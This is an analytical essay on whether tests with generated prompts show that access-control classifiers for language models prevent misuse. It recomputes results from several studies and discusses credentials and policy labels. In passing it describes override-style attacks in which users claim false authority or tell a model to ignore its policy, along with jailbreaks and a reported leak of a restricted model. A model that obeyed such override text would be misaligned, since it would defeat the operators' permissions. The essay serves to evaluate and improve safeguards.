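# How far tests on simulated prompts can show that an access-control classifier prevents misuse

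## What an access-control classifier does and how it is tested

An access-control classifier is a model that sorts requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, into categories, so that a rule can allow, refuse or reroute each one. The rule can also depend on who the user is. AI companies use these classifiers to stop people from using language models for crime or for work on weapons, and other organisations use them to keep confidential material from staff who are not authorised to see it. Developers need some evidence that a classifier works before anyone attacks it in earnest. They often get it by testing the classifier on simulated prompts, which are requests written by researchers or generated by a model rather than sent by real users.

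*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. This is the sense of misuse that matters for access-control classifiers.

### From file permissions to written answers

In an ordinary computer system, when a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) tries to act on an object such as a file, the system checks whether the subject has the right to do so. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) represents these rights as a table called the access matrix. Each subject has a row, each object has a column, and the cell where they meet lists rights such as "read" and "write". When a program tries to read a file, the file handler checks the cell and blocks the attempt if "read" is missing.

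The lookup requires almost no judgement. The object has a fixed name, and the system itself supplies the subject's identity, so the subject cannot forge it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguishes authenticating, which means verifying who is making a request, from authorizing, which means granting that person access to certain information. The US government's wording, reproduced on CSF Tools' *AC-25* page, calls for a checker that nobody can tamper with, that runs on every access, and that is small enough to analyze and test completely.

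When the objects are a language model's answers, nobody can assign them columns in advance, because an answer does not exist until the model writes it and the same content can be worded in many ways. The gate therefore needs a classifier to estimate from the text which column an answer belongs in, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Complete testing is also impossible, because no one can try every request. A tester can only try a sample and infer from the results how the classifier handles the rest.

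### Wybitul's proposal, part by part

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) applies Lampson's scheme to language models. The dilemma arises from dual-use requests, which are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask this, but someone planning harm might ask it too. A system that decides by content alone must treat them alike, so it will either refuse the researcher or help the other person.

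The first part of the design is a set of content categories. The model provider, with help from experts in each field, groups sensitive topics by subject and risk. Existing rules tend to list whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse, so the experts would break each one into smaller pieces of knowledge and assess how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul finds the Chemical Weapons Convention somewhat encouraging because its schedules already list precursors as well as the controlled chemicals.

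Each category is then assigned a level of verification. In the pathogen example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. Identity checks cost under two dollars per user, and Wybitul expects them mainly to leave an audit trail and deter people. In Lampson's terms, verification fills in the row of the matrix by supplying a fact about the user that does not come from what the user says in the chat.

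Next comes classification of the output. Wybitul considers three ways to do it:

- The provider could train separate models with different knowledge and route each user to the right one, which is robust but expensive, since it might mean maintaining dozens of models.
- A single model could hold specialised knowledge in separate modules, and a permission check would run whenever one of them became active.
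- A separate classifier could read the output, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers already do for harmful content.

The third is the most practical, and most tests examine this kind of gate. Such a classifier can use other inputs besides the answer. Shah and colleagues list several, including the prompt, the conversation so far, the user's past conversations and background information about the user. Each extra input reduces privacy, costs money or adds delay.

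The last part is a graded response. If the classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If confidence is low, the system might write the answer but log the exchange and review it before release. Shah and colleagues also mention switching the user to a weaker model that could do less damage. Wybitul would refuse grey-zone requests by default until the user completes verification.

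Wybitul calls this a high-level proposal and says that nobody had validated any of the three classification methods for sorting answers by risk category. The paper's one original measurement estimates how much inconvenience a gate would cause. A keyword search over topic labels in a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations found that 0.85 percent involved pathogen-related biology, so even a crude gate that required verification for all of them would inconvenience few people. The paper did not measure how often a classifier would put an answer in the wrong category, which tests of a gate need to do.

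Companies have since built similar gates. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, offers three tiers to verified security professionals. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle covers authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and the highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants, and all tiers prohibit some activities, such as extortion. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies a comparable scheme on the grounds that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who means to patch it or someone who means to break in. The adoption of these schemes is not evidence of how well their classifiers sort requests, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still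 be blocked from doing work their tier allows.

### Company permissions and dangerous knowledge

People use "access control" for two different jobs here, and they can easily apply a test result for one to the other without noticing.

One job of an access-control classifier is to enforce permissions inside an organisation. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that does this for companies' AI agents. It compares each answer with the agent's intended function and the organisation's policies, and blocks the disclosure of confidential information, among other things. The developers tried four designs: retrieval of similar examples, a language model that classifies the text, a hybrid of the two, and a classifier trained for the purpose. They chose the language model for its balance of speed, ease of deployment and ability to handle varied agents. A company that runs such a gate knows its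 staff and can write down who may see what. If payroll data belongs to the payroll team, for example, somebody can look up that rule to settle a disputed case.

The other job is to limit dangerous knowledge. Here the users are mostly strangers, and the right answer may depend on a purpose that isn't recorded anywhere. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers based on the tool's risk and the type of access a user might receive, and asks developers to weigh security against equitable access. One product can involve both jobs. Once Anthropic has approved a company for its cyber programme, for example, the company's administrator can assign the access by role. But a classifier's high score on payroll questions is weak evidence of how it will do on virology questions, which lack the fairly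 settled answer key that payroll questions have.

### Counting the errors

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of misuse. The gate blocks everything above a chosen score, the threshold. Each request then lands in one of four cells. Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are misuse and 800 are legitimate:

| | Gate blocks | Gate lets through |
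|---|---|---|
| Misuse (200) | 180 correct blocks | 20 misses |
| Legitimate (800) | 40 false alarms | 760 correct passes |

The miss rate is the share of requests the gate should block but lets through, here 20 out of 200, or 10 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, here 40 out of 800, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were misuse, here 180 out of 220, or about 82 percent. Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all prompts that the classifier sorted correctly. Accuracy here is 94 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a gate that let everything through would score 80 percent.

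If a lower threshold makes the gate block 194 of the misuse prompts and 120 of the legitimate ones, the miss rate drops to 3 percent, the false-alarm rate triples to 15 percent, and precision falls to about 62 percent. The classifier is the same as before, and the new threshold only trades fewer misses for more false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

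Operators make this trade deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports in its survey of commercial safeguards that Google's cloud platform lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for four categories of harm. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that the cybersecurity gate on its Claude Fable 5 model blocks out of caution. It says it made this margin larger than for earlier models to be more confident of catching harmful requests.

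### The standard experiment

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists several kinds of evidence a developer can gather about a safeguard. One is a static evaluation, which runs the safeguard on an existing dataset. Another is red-teaming, which means recruiting people or running programs to attack a system before real attackers do. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the requests the safeguard is meant to block.

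In static evaluation, the simpler of the two methods, researchers normally begin by collecting harmful prompts and legitimate ones on neighbouring topics, so that a classifier cannot do well just by reacting to the subject. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test suite for AI agents that use software tools, is a carefully planned example. Its developers fixed eight categories of harm before they built the final cases, and divided cybercrime into 13 further classes. They included legitimate controls to compare with the harmful cases (for fraud, the controls involve verified mandates and audits), and for each case they recorded details such as who had authorisation and where the output would go.

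Each prompt then needs a label, which may come from a human reader, another model, or the instruction that generated the prompt. In the last case, a prompt is labelled harmful because a model was told to write a harmful request. Labels also depend on policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal by topic is not enough for dual-use cybersecurity requests, and proposes that developers assess each prompt on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence. The framework allows for different tolerances of risk, so two careful teams could use it and still disagree about which prompts an access-control classifier should refuse.

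The researchers next split the collection. They use one part to train the classifier, or to refine the instructions they give to a general-purpose model, and set the rest aside. They then run the classifier on the prompts it has not encountered and count the results in each of the four cells. This test can detect a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on peculiarities common to both parts, which come from the same writers or generating model and follow the same instructions and labelling policy.

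### From a test score to prevented misuse

Suppose the gate does well. To get from "it scored well in the test" to "it prevents misuse", one needs at least five premises:

1. The labels track misuse. A label attaches to a text, while misuse depends partly on what the person intends to do with the answer.
2. The test prompts resemble real ones. This has to hold for the attacks and also for production traffic, the requests that real users send to a deployed system, since ordinary users are the ones who suffer the false alarms.
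3. The performance holds when attackers adapt. A fixed list of prompts stays the same after a refusal, whereas a person can try something else.
4. The error rates are tolerable at real frequencies. Misuse made up a fifth of the prompts in the example above only because the example says so. If the base rate, the share of all requests that are misuse, is much lower in practice, then most blocked requests may be legitimate even though neither error rate has changed.
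5. Blocking a request prevents harm. The person may find the same help elsewhere, or may never have been able to carry out the plan.

Versions of this inference appear in developers' own reasoning. Shah and colleagues describe the simplest version, which is that if developers cannot cause harm with the model in a test, outsiders cannot either. They call this argument naive and say it needs supplementing, partly because a bad actor may put in far more effort than the developer did.

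*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to supply what is missing. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper presents one for a hypothetical developer, because Clymer and colleagues found it hard to connect results from existing evaluations to real decisions. The developer has to defend several of the premises as explicit claims. The set of harmful requests must be representative of what users seeking help with the harm would ask. The red-teamers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with competitive resources and good incentives. A separate model must then estimate harm from the time the red-teamers needed to get past the safeguards and how long a real novice would persist. Premise 4 has no full counterpart,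 because the outline concerns risk and makes no claim about false alarms, so a developer could satisfy every claim with a gate that legitimate users found intolerable.

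## A small experiment on generated prompts, step by step

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can learn to answer a question for one employee and refuse it for another. The experiment concerns company permissions, not dangerous knowledge. It uses a common method, which is to invent users, generate prompts, train several models and count the errors. The published tables are detailed enough to recompute the main results, and some of those results change when recomputed.

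### An invented company and its questions

The researchers invented two organisation charts with 20 roles each. In the Basic chart, a chief executive directly supervises 19 people. In the Office chart, the chief executive supervises four department managers, who each supervise three or four people. Managers inherit the permissions of everyone below them.

They then made two datasets for each chart. For the synthetic dataset, they described each role and its access range to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for 100 realistic questions with responses. A typical item is a request for the latest vulnerability scan of the company's systems, which the IT manager may see but an HR specialist may not. They also generated 200 questions that anyone in the company may ask.

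The other dataset reuses Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions and answers from the software company Databricks. A clustering algorithm grouped instructions with similar text, and the clusters determined who could ask what. The resulting permissions can be odd, as in one example where the chief executive may learn the name of Amsterdam's largest train station but the HR manager may not. This is partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model can keep access rights apart when the content is similar.

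As a quality check, they read 100 of the synthetic question-and-response pairs and judged that over 96 percent were relevant to the role and properly answered. They did not check whether the other roles should be refused, which matters most for an access-control classifier.

To make training data, the researchers paired each question with four roles: the lowest role allowed to ask it, that role's immediate superior, a role without permission, and a role that does not exist in the company. The first two count as "grant" and the others as "deny". This gave 6,000 training items for each combination of dataset and chart, which implies only about 1,500 distinct questions per combination.

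The experiment compared three designs, with six models in each. One uses classifiers from the BERT family, which are small models that read text and output a category. Another uses general-purpose language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output True or False. The last uses the same language models, fine-tuned to either answer the question or refuse it. With four datasets and three random seeds, this comes to 216 training runs.

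### Violations without an attacker

Each test set has 1,000 items, of which the gate should grant 500 and refuse 500. Half of the items use new questions, and half use training questions that GPT-4.1 mini reworded. The 500 simulated violations are of three types:

- 300 have the wrong role, such as a junior employee asking for the chief executive's material.
- 100 have an unknown role that is not on the organisation chart.
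- 100 have a corrupted role string, such as "1..2" where the system would normally write "1.2".

None of these items simulates an attempt to deceive the gate. A wrong-role item is an ordinary question with the wrong person's role attached. Detecting unknown and corrupted roles doesn't require a language model, since a few lines of conventional code could compare the role with a staff list and reject anything that isn't on it. So the 300 wrong-role items are the most useful part of the test.

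The researchers ran a separate test with misleading prompts, in which the user falsely claims authority or tells the model to ignore the policy. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller language models, refused 70 percent of these on average. After training on similar prompts, it refused 87 percent, but its refusal rate rose from 71 to 98 percent on one dataset and only from 69 to 70 percent on another. The training and test attacks also used the same few kinds of opening phrase. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that the model learned to recognise those phrases than that it learned to ignore false claims in general.

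### What 90 percent accuracy left out

ModernBERT Large, a recent member of the BERT family, had the highest accuracy on the Dolly data, at 90.0 percent, and scored 80.8 percent on the synthetic data. Almheiri and colleagues treat a grant as the positive outcome, so the "false positive" rates they report are miss rates, the share of unauthorised requests that were granted. Despite its 90 percent accuracy on the Dolly data, the classifier granted 18.9 percent of unauthorised requests there, and the same design granted 39.3 percent on the synthetic data. The false-alarm rates, reported as false negatives, were much lower, at 4.7 and 7.1 percent.

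These numbers don't fit the stated test set. If half of the items are violations, accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates, which gives 88.2 and 76.8 percent. The published accuracies fit a test of 800 items, the 500 permitted requests and the 300 wrong-role requests, so they appear to leave out the unknown and corrupted roles. The researchers report those results separately. ModernBERT Large refused 99.8 percent of requests with unknown roles on both datasets, but only about 48 percent of those with corrupted roles. It wrongly granted 21.6 percent of all 500 violations on the Dolly data and 34.0 percent on the synthetic data.

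The smaller denominator also makes accuracy look better. On 500 permitted and 300 forbidden requests, a gate that granted everything would score 62.5 percent.

The paper gives a spread for each result, such as 90.0 ± 3.2 percent and 80.8 ± 8.5 percent for ModernBERT Large. A reader could take this as the variation across three runs of one experiment. In fact it pools three runs on each of two organisation charts, and the charts differ a great deal:

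| Model and data | Chart | Accuracy | Miss rate, wrong role | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, Dolly | Basic | 92.6% | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| | Office | 87.4% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| ModernBERT Large, synthetic | Basic | 84.5% | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| | Office | 77.1% | 53.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B classifier, synthetic | Basic | 97.0% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| | Office | 81.7% | 46.7% | 2.0% |
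| RoBERTa Large, Dolly | Basic | 85.8% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| | Office | 63.8% | 99.7% | 0.8% |

The Llama classifier had the best accuracy on the synthetic data, averaging 89.3 percent over both charts. Its miss rate averaged 25.2 percent but differed widely between the two companies. The classifier worked fairly well in one and granted almost half of the wrong-role requests in the other. The researchers attribute the lower scores on the Office chart to its deeper hierarchy, which seems plausible, but with only two charts it is hard to separate the effect of depth from that of their other differences.

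### Other ways to build the test

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, also separate users with the wrong permission from users with none. They expect the wrong-permission case to be harder, because the model has to compare two sets of permissions and can't simply reject the user as an outsider. Almheiri's results fit this, since nearly all of the models refused almost every unknown role but struggled with colleagues.

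A more substantial change is to replace generated permissions with rules that a program can check. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) did this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. They gave each database four roles, whose access ranged from the full database to a few harmless tables. A program then labelled each question "permit" if the role could see every table and column needed to answer it, and "deny" otherwise. The policies are still invented, but what they require is clear. The tests are also larger, with about 19,600 queries over 153 databases for Spider and 35,800 over 80 databases for BIRD.

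In a test that Almheiri's study lacks, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on Spider and then tested it on both Spider and BIRD. They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect gate scores 1. Mistral-7B scored 0.933 on new Spider items and 0.663 on BIRD. The Spider test already used new questions and new combinations of database and role, so holding those out was not enough to predict performance on another collection.

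Scores also fell as the policies got longer. For a two-step design, in which one model writes the database query and another checks it against the policy, F1 dropped from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones. Klisura and colleagues report that wrong permits rose from 5.5 to 33.0 percent, but also that the design caught 97.4 percent of what it should have refused under long policies, which would leave only 2.6 percent wrongly permitted. Either the 97.4 percent refers to permits, or the 33.0 percent refers to wrong refusals. The decline in F1 is clear enough, but I would not quote the 33.0 percent as a miss rate.

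*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses paired scenarios to prevent a one-sided gate from scoring well. It has 135 pairs, written for AI agents that read documents and use tools. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request and differ in one fact supplied by the system, such as whether it has verified a document's author. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other, and it passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always refuses or always acts therefore scores zero.

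Ten models at the frontier in spring 2026 passed an average of 49 percent of pairs when given each document's source and a list of permissions. They still failed to carry out 37 percent of authorised requests. A perfect external check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate only to 63 percent, because it couldn't make a model carry out a request it had declined. These models are far more capable than the ones Almheiri's team fine-tuned, so model size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

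Two studies that share five authors illustrate how much a test's result depends on what it counts. Both control a model by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to match the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 synthetic questions for five company departments and measured violations by how often restricted terms appeared in the answers. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about medical and administrative records and counted answers that disclosed restricted information.

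Without access control, Llama models of about the same size had a violation rate of 2.5 percent in the departmental test and 96.8 percent in the records test. The methods under study reduced these rates to 0.7 percent and zero. Both final rates are low, but the drop from 96.8 percent is much better evidence that the method had an effect.

Both teams added attacks in which the user pretends to have higher privileges. These succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time against the departmental method, which assumes that nobody steals credentials. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many attack prompts they used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for that figure. For the records method, leakage on the Llama model rose from zero to 1.0 percent under attack. Sun and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee against stronger adversaries.

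Another approach avoids judging prompts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version of Wybitul's idea of keeping specialised knowledge in separate modules. They train a model so that virology, for example, is concentrated in a part that the operator can switch off. They then test how well the reduced model predicts text on the removed subject, before and after someone tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. This test avoids the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but the researchers have to decide how much effort to allow the attacker. In their main experiments they allowed about half a million tokens of training text, which they describe as a limited adversary.

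### How much a clean pass can support

A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero, because the tester may have been lucky.

If the gate misses a share *p* of violations, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5 percent for any reasonably large *n*. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate after zero misses, and call this the rule of three.

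| Violations tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer would need about 47,000 trials to claim a bound of 1 in 10,000. Few experiments on generated prompts are anywhere near this size.

The rule applies to some of Almheiri's best results. Four of the six BERT-type classifiers refused every unknown role in the Dolly tests. Each test set contained 100 such items, so each perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 percent. Repeating the training with three seeds does not increase the number of independent trials to 300, because every run is tested on the same items. In another experiment, a model refused every question about politics, a topic the researchers had banned for all roles. That test used 50 held-out questions,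 so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6 percent.

The number of items also limits precision when a gate does make mistakes. A measured miss rate of 18.9 percent on 300 independent requests has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. But ModernBERT Large's results for the two organisation charts differ by 14 points on the Dolly data and by 28 points on the synthetic data. Adding more questions for the same two companies would do little to address this variation.

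### Why 1,000 prompts can be worth far fewer

The rule of three assumes independent trials, meaning that once the overall miss rate is known, the result on one prompt doesn't help predict the result on the next. Generated prompts usually violate this assumption.

In the synthetic dataset, one instruction asked GPT-4.1 mini for 100 questions about a role. Models tend to reuse topics and sentence patterns in such lists, so a gate that misclassifies one question is more likely to misclassify others in the list. Likewise, a gate that grants a forbidden question will probably grant a paraphrase of it. The problem is worse for attacks made from a template. If 100 attack prompts combine three kinds of misleading phrase with different questions, and the phrase decides the outcome, the test may be closer to three independent trials than to 100.

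Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* prompts come in batches of *m*, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same batch, the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 prompts come in 20 batches of 50, a correlation of only 0.1 within batches makes them equivalent to about 170 independent prompts. The upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score then rises from 0.3 percent to about 1.8 percent. If every batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the effective sample size would be 20 and the bound about 15 percent. These correlations are illustrative, because Almheiri and colleagues don't break their errors down by role, so nobody can estimate ρ from their tables. The correction is also only approximate for very small miss rates.

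The right sample size also depends on the claim. Counting questions is enough to test whether a gate works on this company's questions, but testing whether a design works for companies generally requires counting companies, and Almheiri's experiment has two. By the same reasoning, the 153 databases in the Spider test are a better guide to its effective sample size than its 19,600 queries.

Corrections of this kind don't address the choice of generator. Thirty thousand prompts from GPT-4.1 mini could tightly bound the miss rate on that model's prompts, but real employees might ask different questions. The generated prompts could even all contain some accidental cue that gives away their label.

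### What small experiments are good for

Small experiments are still useful. They need few enough resources to run on many designs, so one team could train 18 combinations of model and method. They can also be repeated. The prompts and code from Almheiri's study are public, so anyone can run the same items again after changing a model to see if the change broke something.

Tests on simulated prompts are particularly useful for comparing designs. When two gates face the same prompts, an unusually easy or hard set affects both, so the difference between their scores can be informative even if neither score would carry over to real use. Siu and colleagues compare conditions this way, using a test based on the scenario pairs where two conditions give different outcomes. In the database study, adding a separate checking step raised the F1 of an untrained Mistral-7B on Spider from 0.599 to 0.874.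 Unrepresentative questions alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The comparison has to use the same items, though. Almheiri and colleagues report that writing roles as job titles instead of numbers reduced wrong grants from 26.2 to 18.8 percent, but only the job-title rate includes requests from unknown roles, which the gates nearly always refused. On wrong-role requests alone, the rate fell only from 26.2 to 24.6 percent. The fall in false alarms, from 9.1 to 5.0 percent, does not have this problem.

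Small gaps between designs also need careful interpretation. On the Dolly data, ModernBERT Large, a BERT-type classifier, scored 90.0 percent accuracy and the best language-model classifier scored 88.8 percent, a difference well within the spread of the results. Yet the researchers conclude that fine-tuned language models consistently outperform BERT-type classifiers, and they cite the 90.0 percent score as support.

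A small test gives its strongest evidence when the classifier fails. RoBERTa Large granted 99.7 percent of 300 wrong-role requests on the Office chart with the Dolly data. Nobody had disguised those requests, and there is little reason to expect the classifier to do better against people who try to get past it. A developer can reject it for that setting without running 30,000 prompts or making the prompts realistic. If it had refused all 300 requests, its miss rate on similar prompts could still have been as high as 1 percent, and the test would have provided very little evidence about determined users.

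A flaw in the test can also cause a failure. A gate that lets the HR manager find out the name of a train station in Amsterdam has broken the dataset's rule, but it may only have failed to learn a rule that makes no sense. Failures on the vulnerability-scan question are more worrying, because a real company might well have the rule that question tests.

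## What the labels and recorded actions stand for

A tester may record a prompt as "harmful" and the response as "refused", but neither record is the same as misuse or its prevention. The tester may also credit the classifier with a refusal that another part of the system made.

### Harm has to be inferred

In social science, construct validity means whether a measurement captures the intended concept. Two standard checks are whether tests of the same concept give similar results (convergent validity) and whether tests of different concepts agree less (discriminant validity).

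*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks (public test sets with a scoring rule), using results from 53 models. Benchmarks for refusal and for detecting unsafe content often did badly on the first check, because the correlation between the model rankings from two such benchmarks was frequently near zero or negative. A high rank on one is therefore weak evidence about how a model would do on another. The benchmarks may still be well made, since "refusal" may cover several different things. Having a language model grade the answers also made benchmarks resemble one another more than sharing a concept did.

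Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, chose five benchmarks that one might expect to agree, because all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They collected answers from 13 open models and applied all five scoring methods to the same answers. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own method, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97 percent of answers unsafe. The other four methods rated between 12 and 45 percent unsafe, and the lowest figure came from a method that requires specific harmful details.

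Agreement also varied by subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 on fraud but only 0.29 on privacy. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, but it fits the contrast between company permissions and dangerous knowledge, since a test works better when people can say concretely what counts as a violation.

### The same words from different people

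Suppose 1,000 people send the same question to an access-control classifier, and 10 of them mean harm. If the classifier receives only the text, its 1,000 inputs are identical, so it must either allow them all, including the 10 from people who mean harm, or refuse them all, including the 990 from people with legitimate reasons. More training data or a larger model won't help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups.

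Refusing these requests at random doesn't help either. If the gate refuses a share *q* of them, it misses 1 − *q* of the misuse and blocks *q* of the legitimate use, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate always add up to 100 percent.

Real requests are not all identical, so a text classifier can usually do better than this. Youden's *J* is a convenient measure of performance, defined as the share of misuse the gate blocks minus the share of legitimate use it blocks. It is 0 for the identical question and 1 for a perfect gate. The highest *J* any text-only classifier can reach depends on how much the wording of harmful requests differs from that of legitimate ones. Suppose 60 percent of harmful requests use wording that legitimate users never use, and the other 40 percent look just like ordinary requests. The best classifier could then block the 60 percent without blocking any legitimate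 ones. To block half of the rest as well, it would have to block half of all legitimate requests.

A test set can hide this limit by giving each prompt a single label. If researchers label the question "harmful", refusing it counts as correct, and the results leave out the 990 legitimate senders. In an example from *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a notary preparing for a signing and a person planning to impersonate someone might both ask which documents are needed to verify someone's identity. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar problem in real use, where people may ask the same model to polish a phishing email or to write a reply that strings a scammer along.

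Some researchers write matched prompts to make intent testable. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, keeping the type of task and the area of harm fixed. This prevents a model from scoring well just because the malicious prompts are more technical. Models often handled dual-use prompts differently after small changes in wording. But researchers can vary intent in a prompt only by expressing it somehow in the text, so a model that passes such a test has learned to respond to the intent that people reveal. A real misuser has good reason to leave that intent out or to lie about it.

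### What a credential adds

A verified credential supplies a fact that the text lacks, which is why Wybitul's framework relies on it. Suppose that 900 of the 990 legitimate senders hold a credential, and so does one of the 10 senders who mean harm. A gate that answers only credential holders has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent, even though the text alone doesn't help tell the two groups apart. This improvement depends on how many legitimate users get verified and how many misusers hold a credential, not on the classifier's skill with language.

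OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the same prompt can get a different answer depending on the user's credentials. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working demonstration of a published software vulnerability, but it writes one for a vetted defender. If the defender then asks to run the demonstration against a live system, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

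In most simulations, the credential is true by construction. When Almheiri and colleagues attached the role "HR specialist" to a question, no experimental condition existed in which someone else had borrowed the HR specialist's account. Such a test measures how well a gate applies permissions when it knows who the user is. Suppose the gate misses a share *m* of misuse by people without a credential, and a share *c* of misuse comes from people whose credential it accepts. If it answers everyone with an accepted credential, the overall miss rate is

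*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

With *m* at 1 percent and *c* at 10 percent, this is 10.9 percent. A perfect classifier would reduce it only to 10 percent.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), which tests how models handle biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some material that other users don't get. It also lists obstacles: people may share or fake credentials, institutions differ in their oversight and capacity for monitoring, and intent is harder to verify than identity. Intent would remain a problem even if nobody stole a credential, because someone with a real laboratory job can still plan harm.

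Restricted access has already failed at least once, according to press reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that member's access to help guess the model's location. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so this is evidence of unauthorised access but not of harm. Testing a classifier on prompts would not have revealed this weakness, however accurate the classifier was.

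OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models, which should reduce account theft but does little to stop users from lending out their accounts. OpenAI also says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised, neither of which can be determined from a user's name.

### Labels that follow a policy

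Even with full knowledge of the user, someone has to decide what the gate should block. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
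| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

These categories reflect a judgement about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but prohibits them because of their potential for harm. A block that correctly applies this policy can therefore stop legitimate work.

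The correct label can also change while the prompt stays the same. Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models can easily find them, and as high-risk otherwise. A competitor's new model could therefore move a prompt from high-risk to low-risk. Fraud without a malware or other cyber element is outside the scope of these classifiers, so a test that included ordinary scam prompts would record misses on requests the classifiers were never designed to catch.

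The choice of policy can matter more to the score than the classifier does. Suppose a test has 250 prompts in each category, and a gate blocks all of the prohibited and high-risk prompts, 100 of the low-risk ones and 10 of the benign ones. Its error rates depend on which categories the tester labels as misuse:

| Categories labelled as misuse | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited only | 0% | 48% |
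| Prohibited and high-risk | 0% | 22% |
| All except benign | 20% | 4% |

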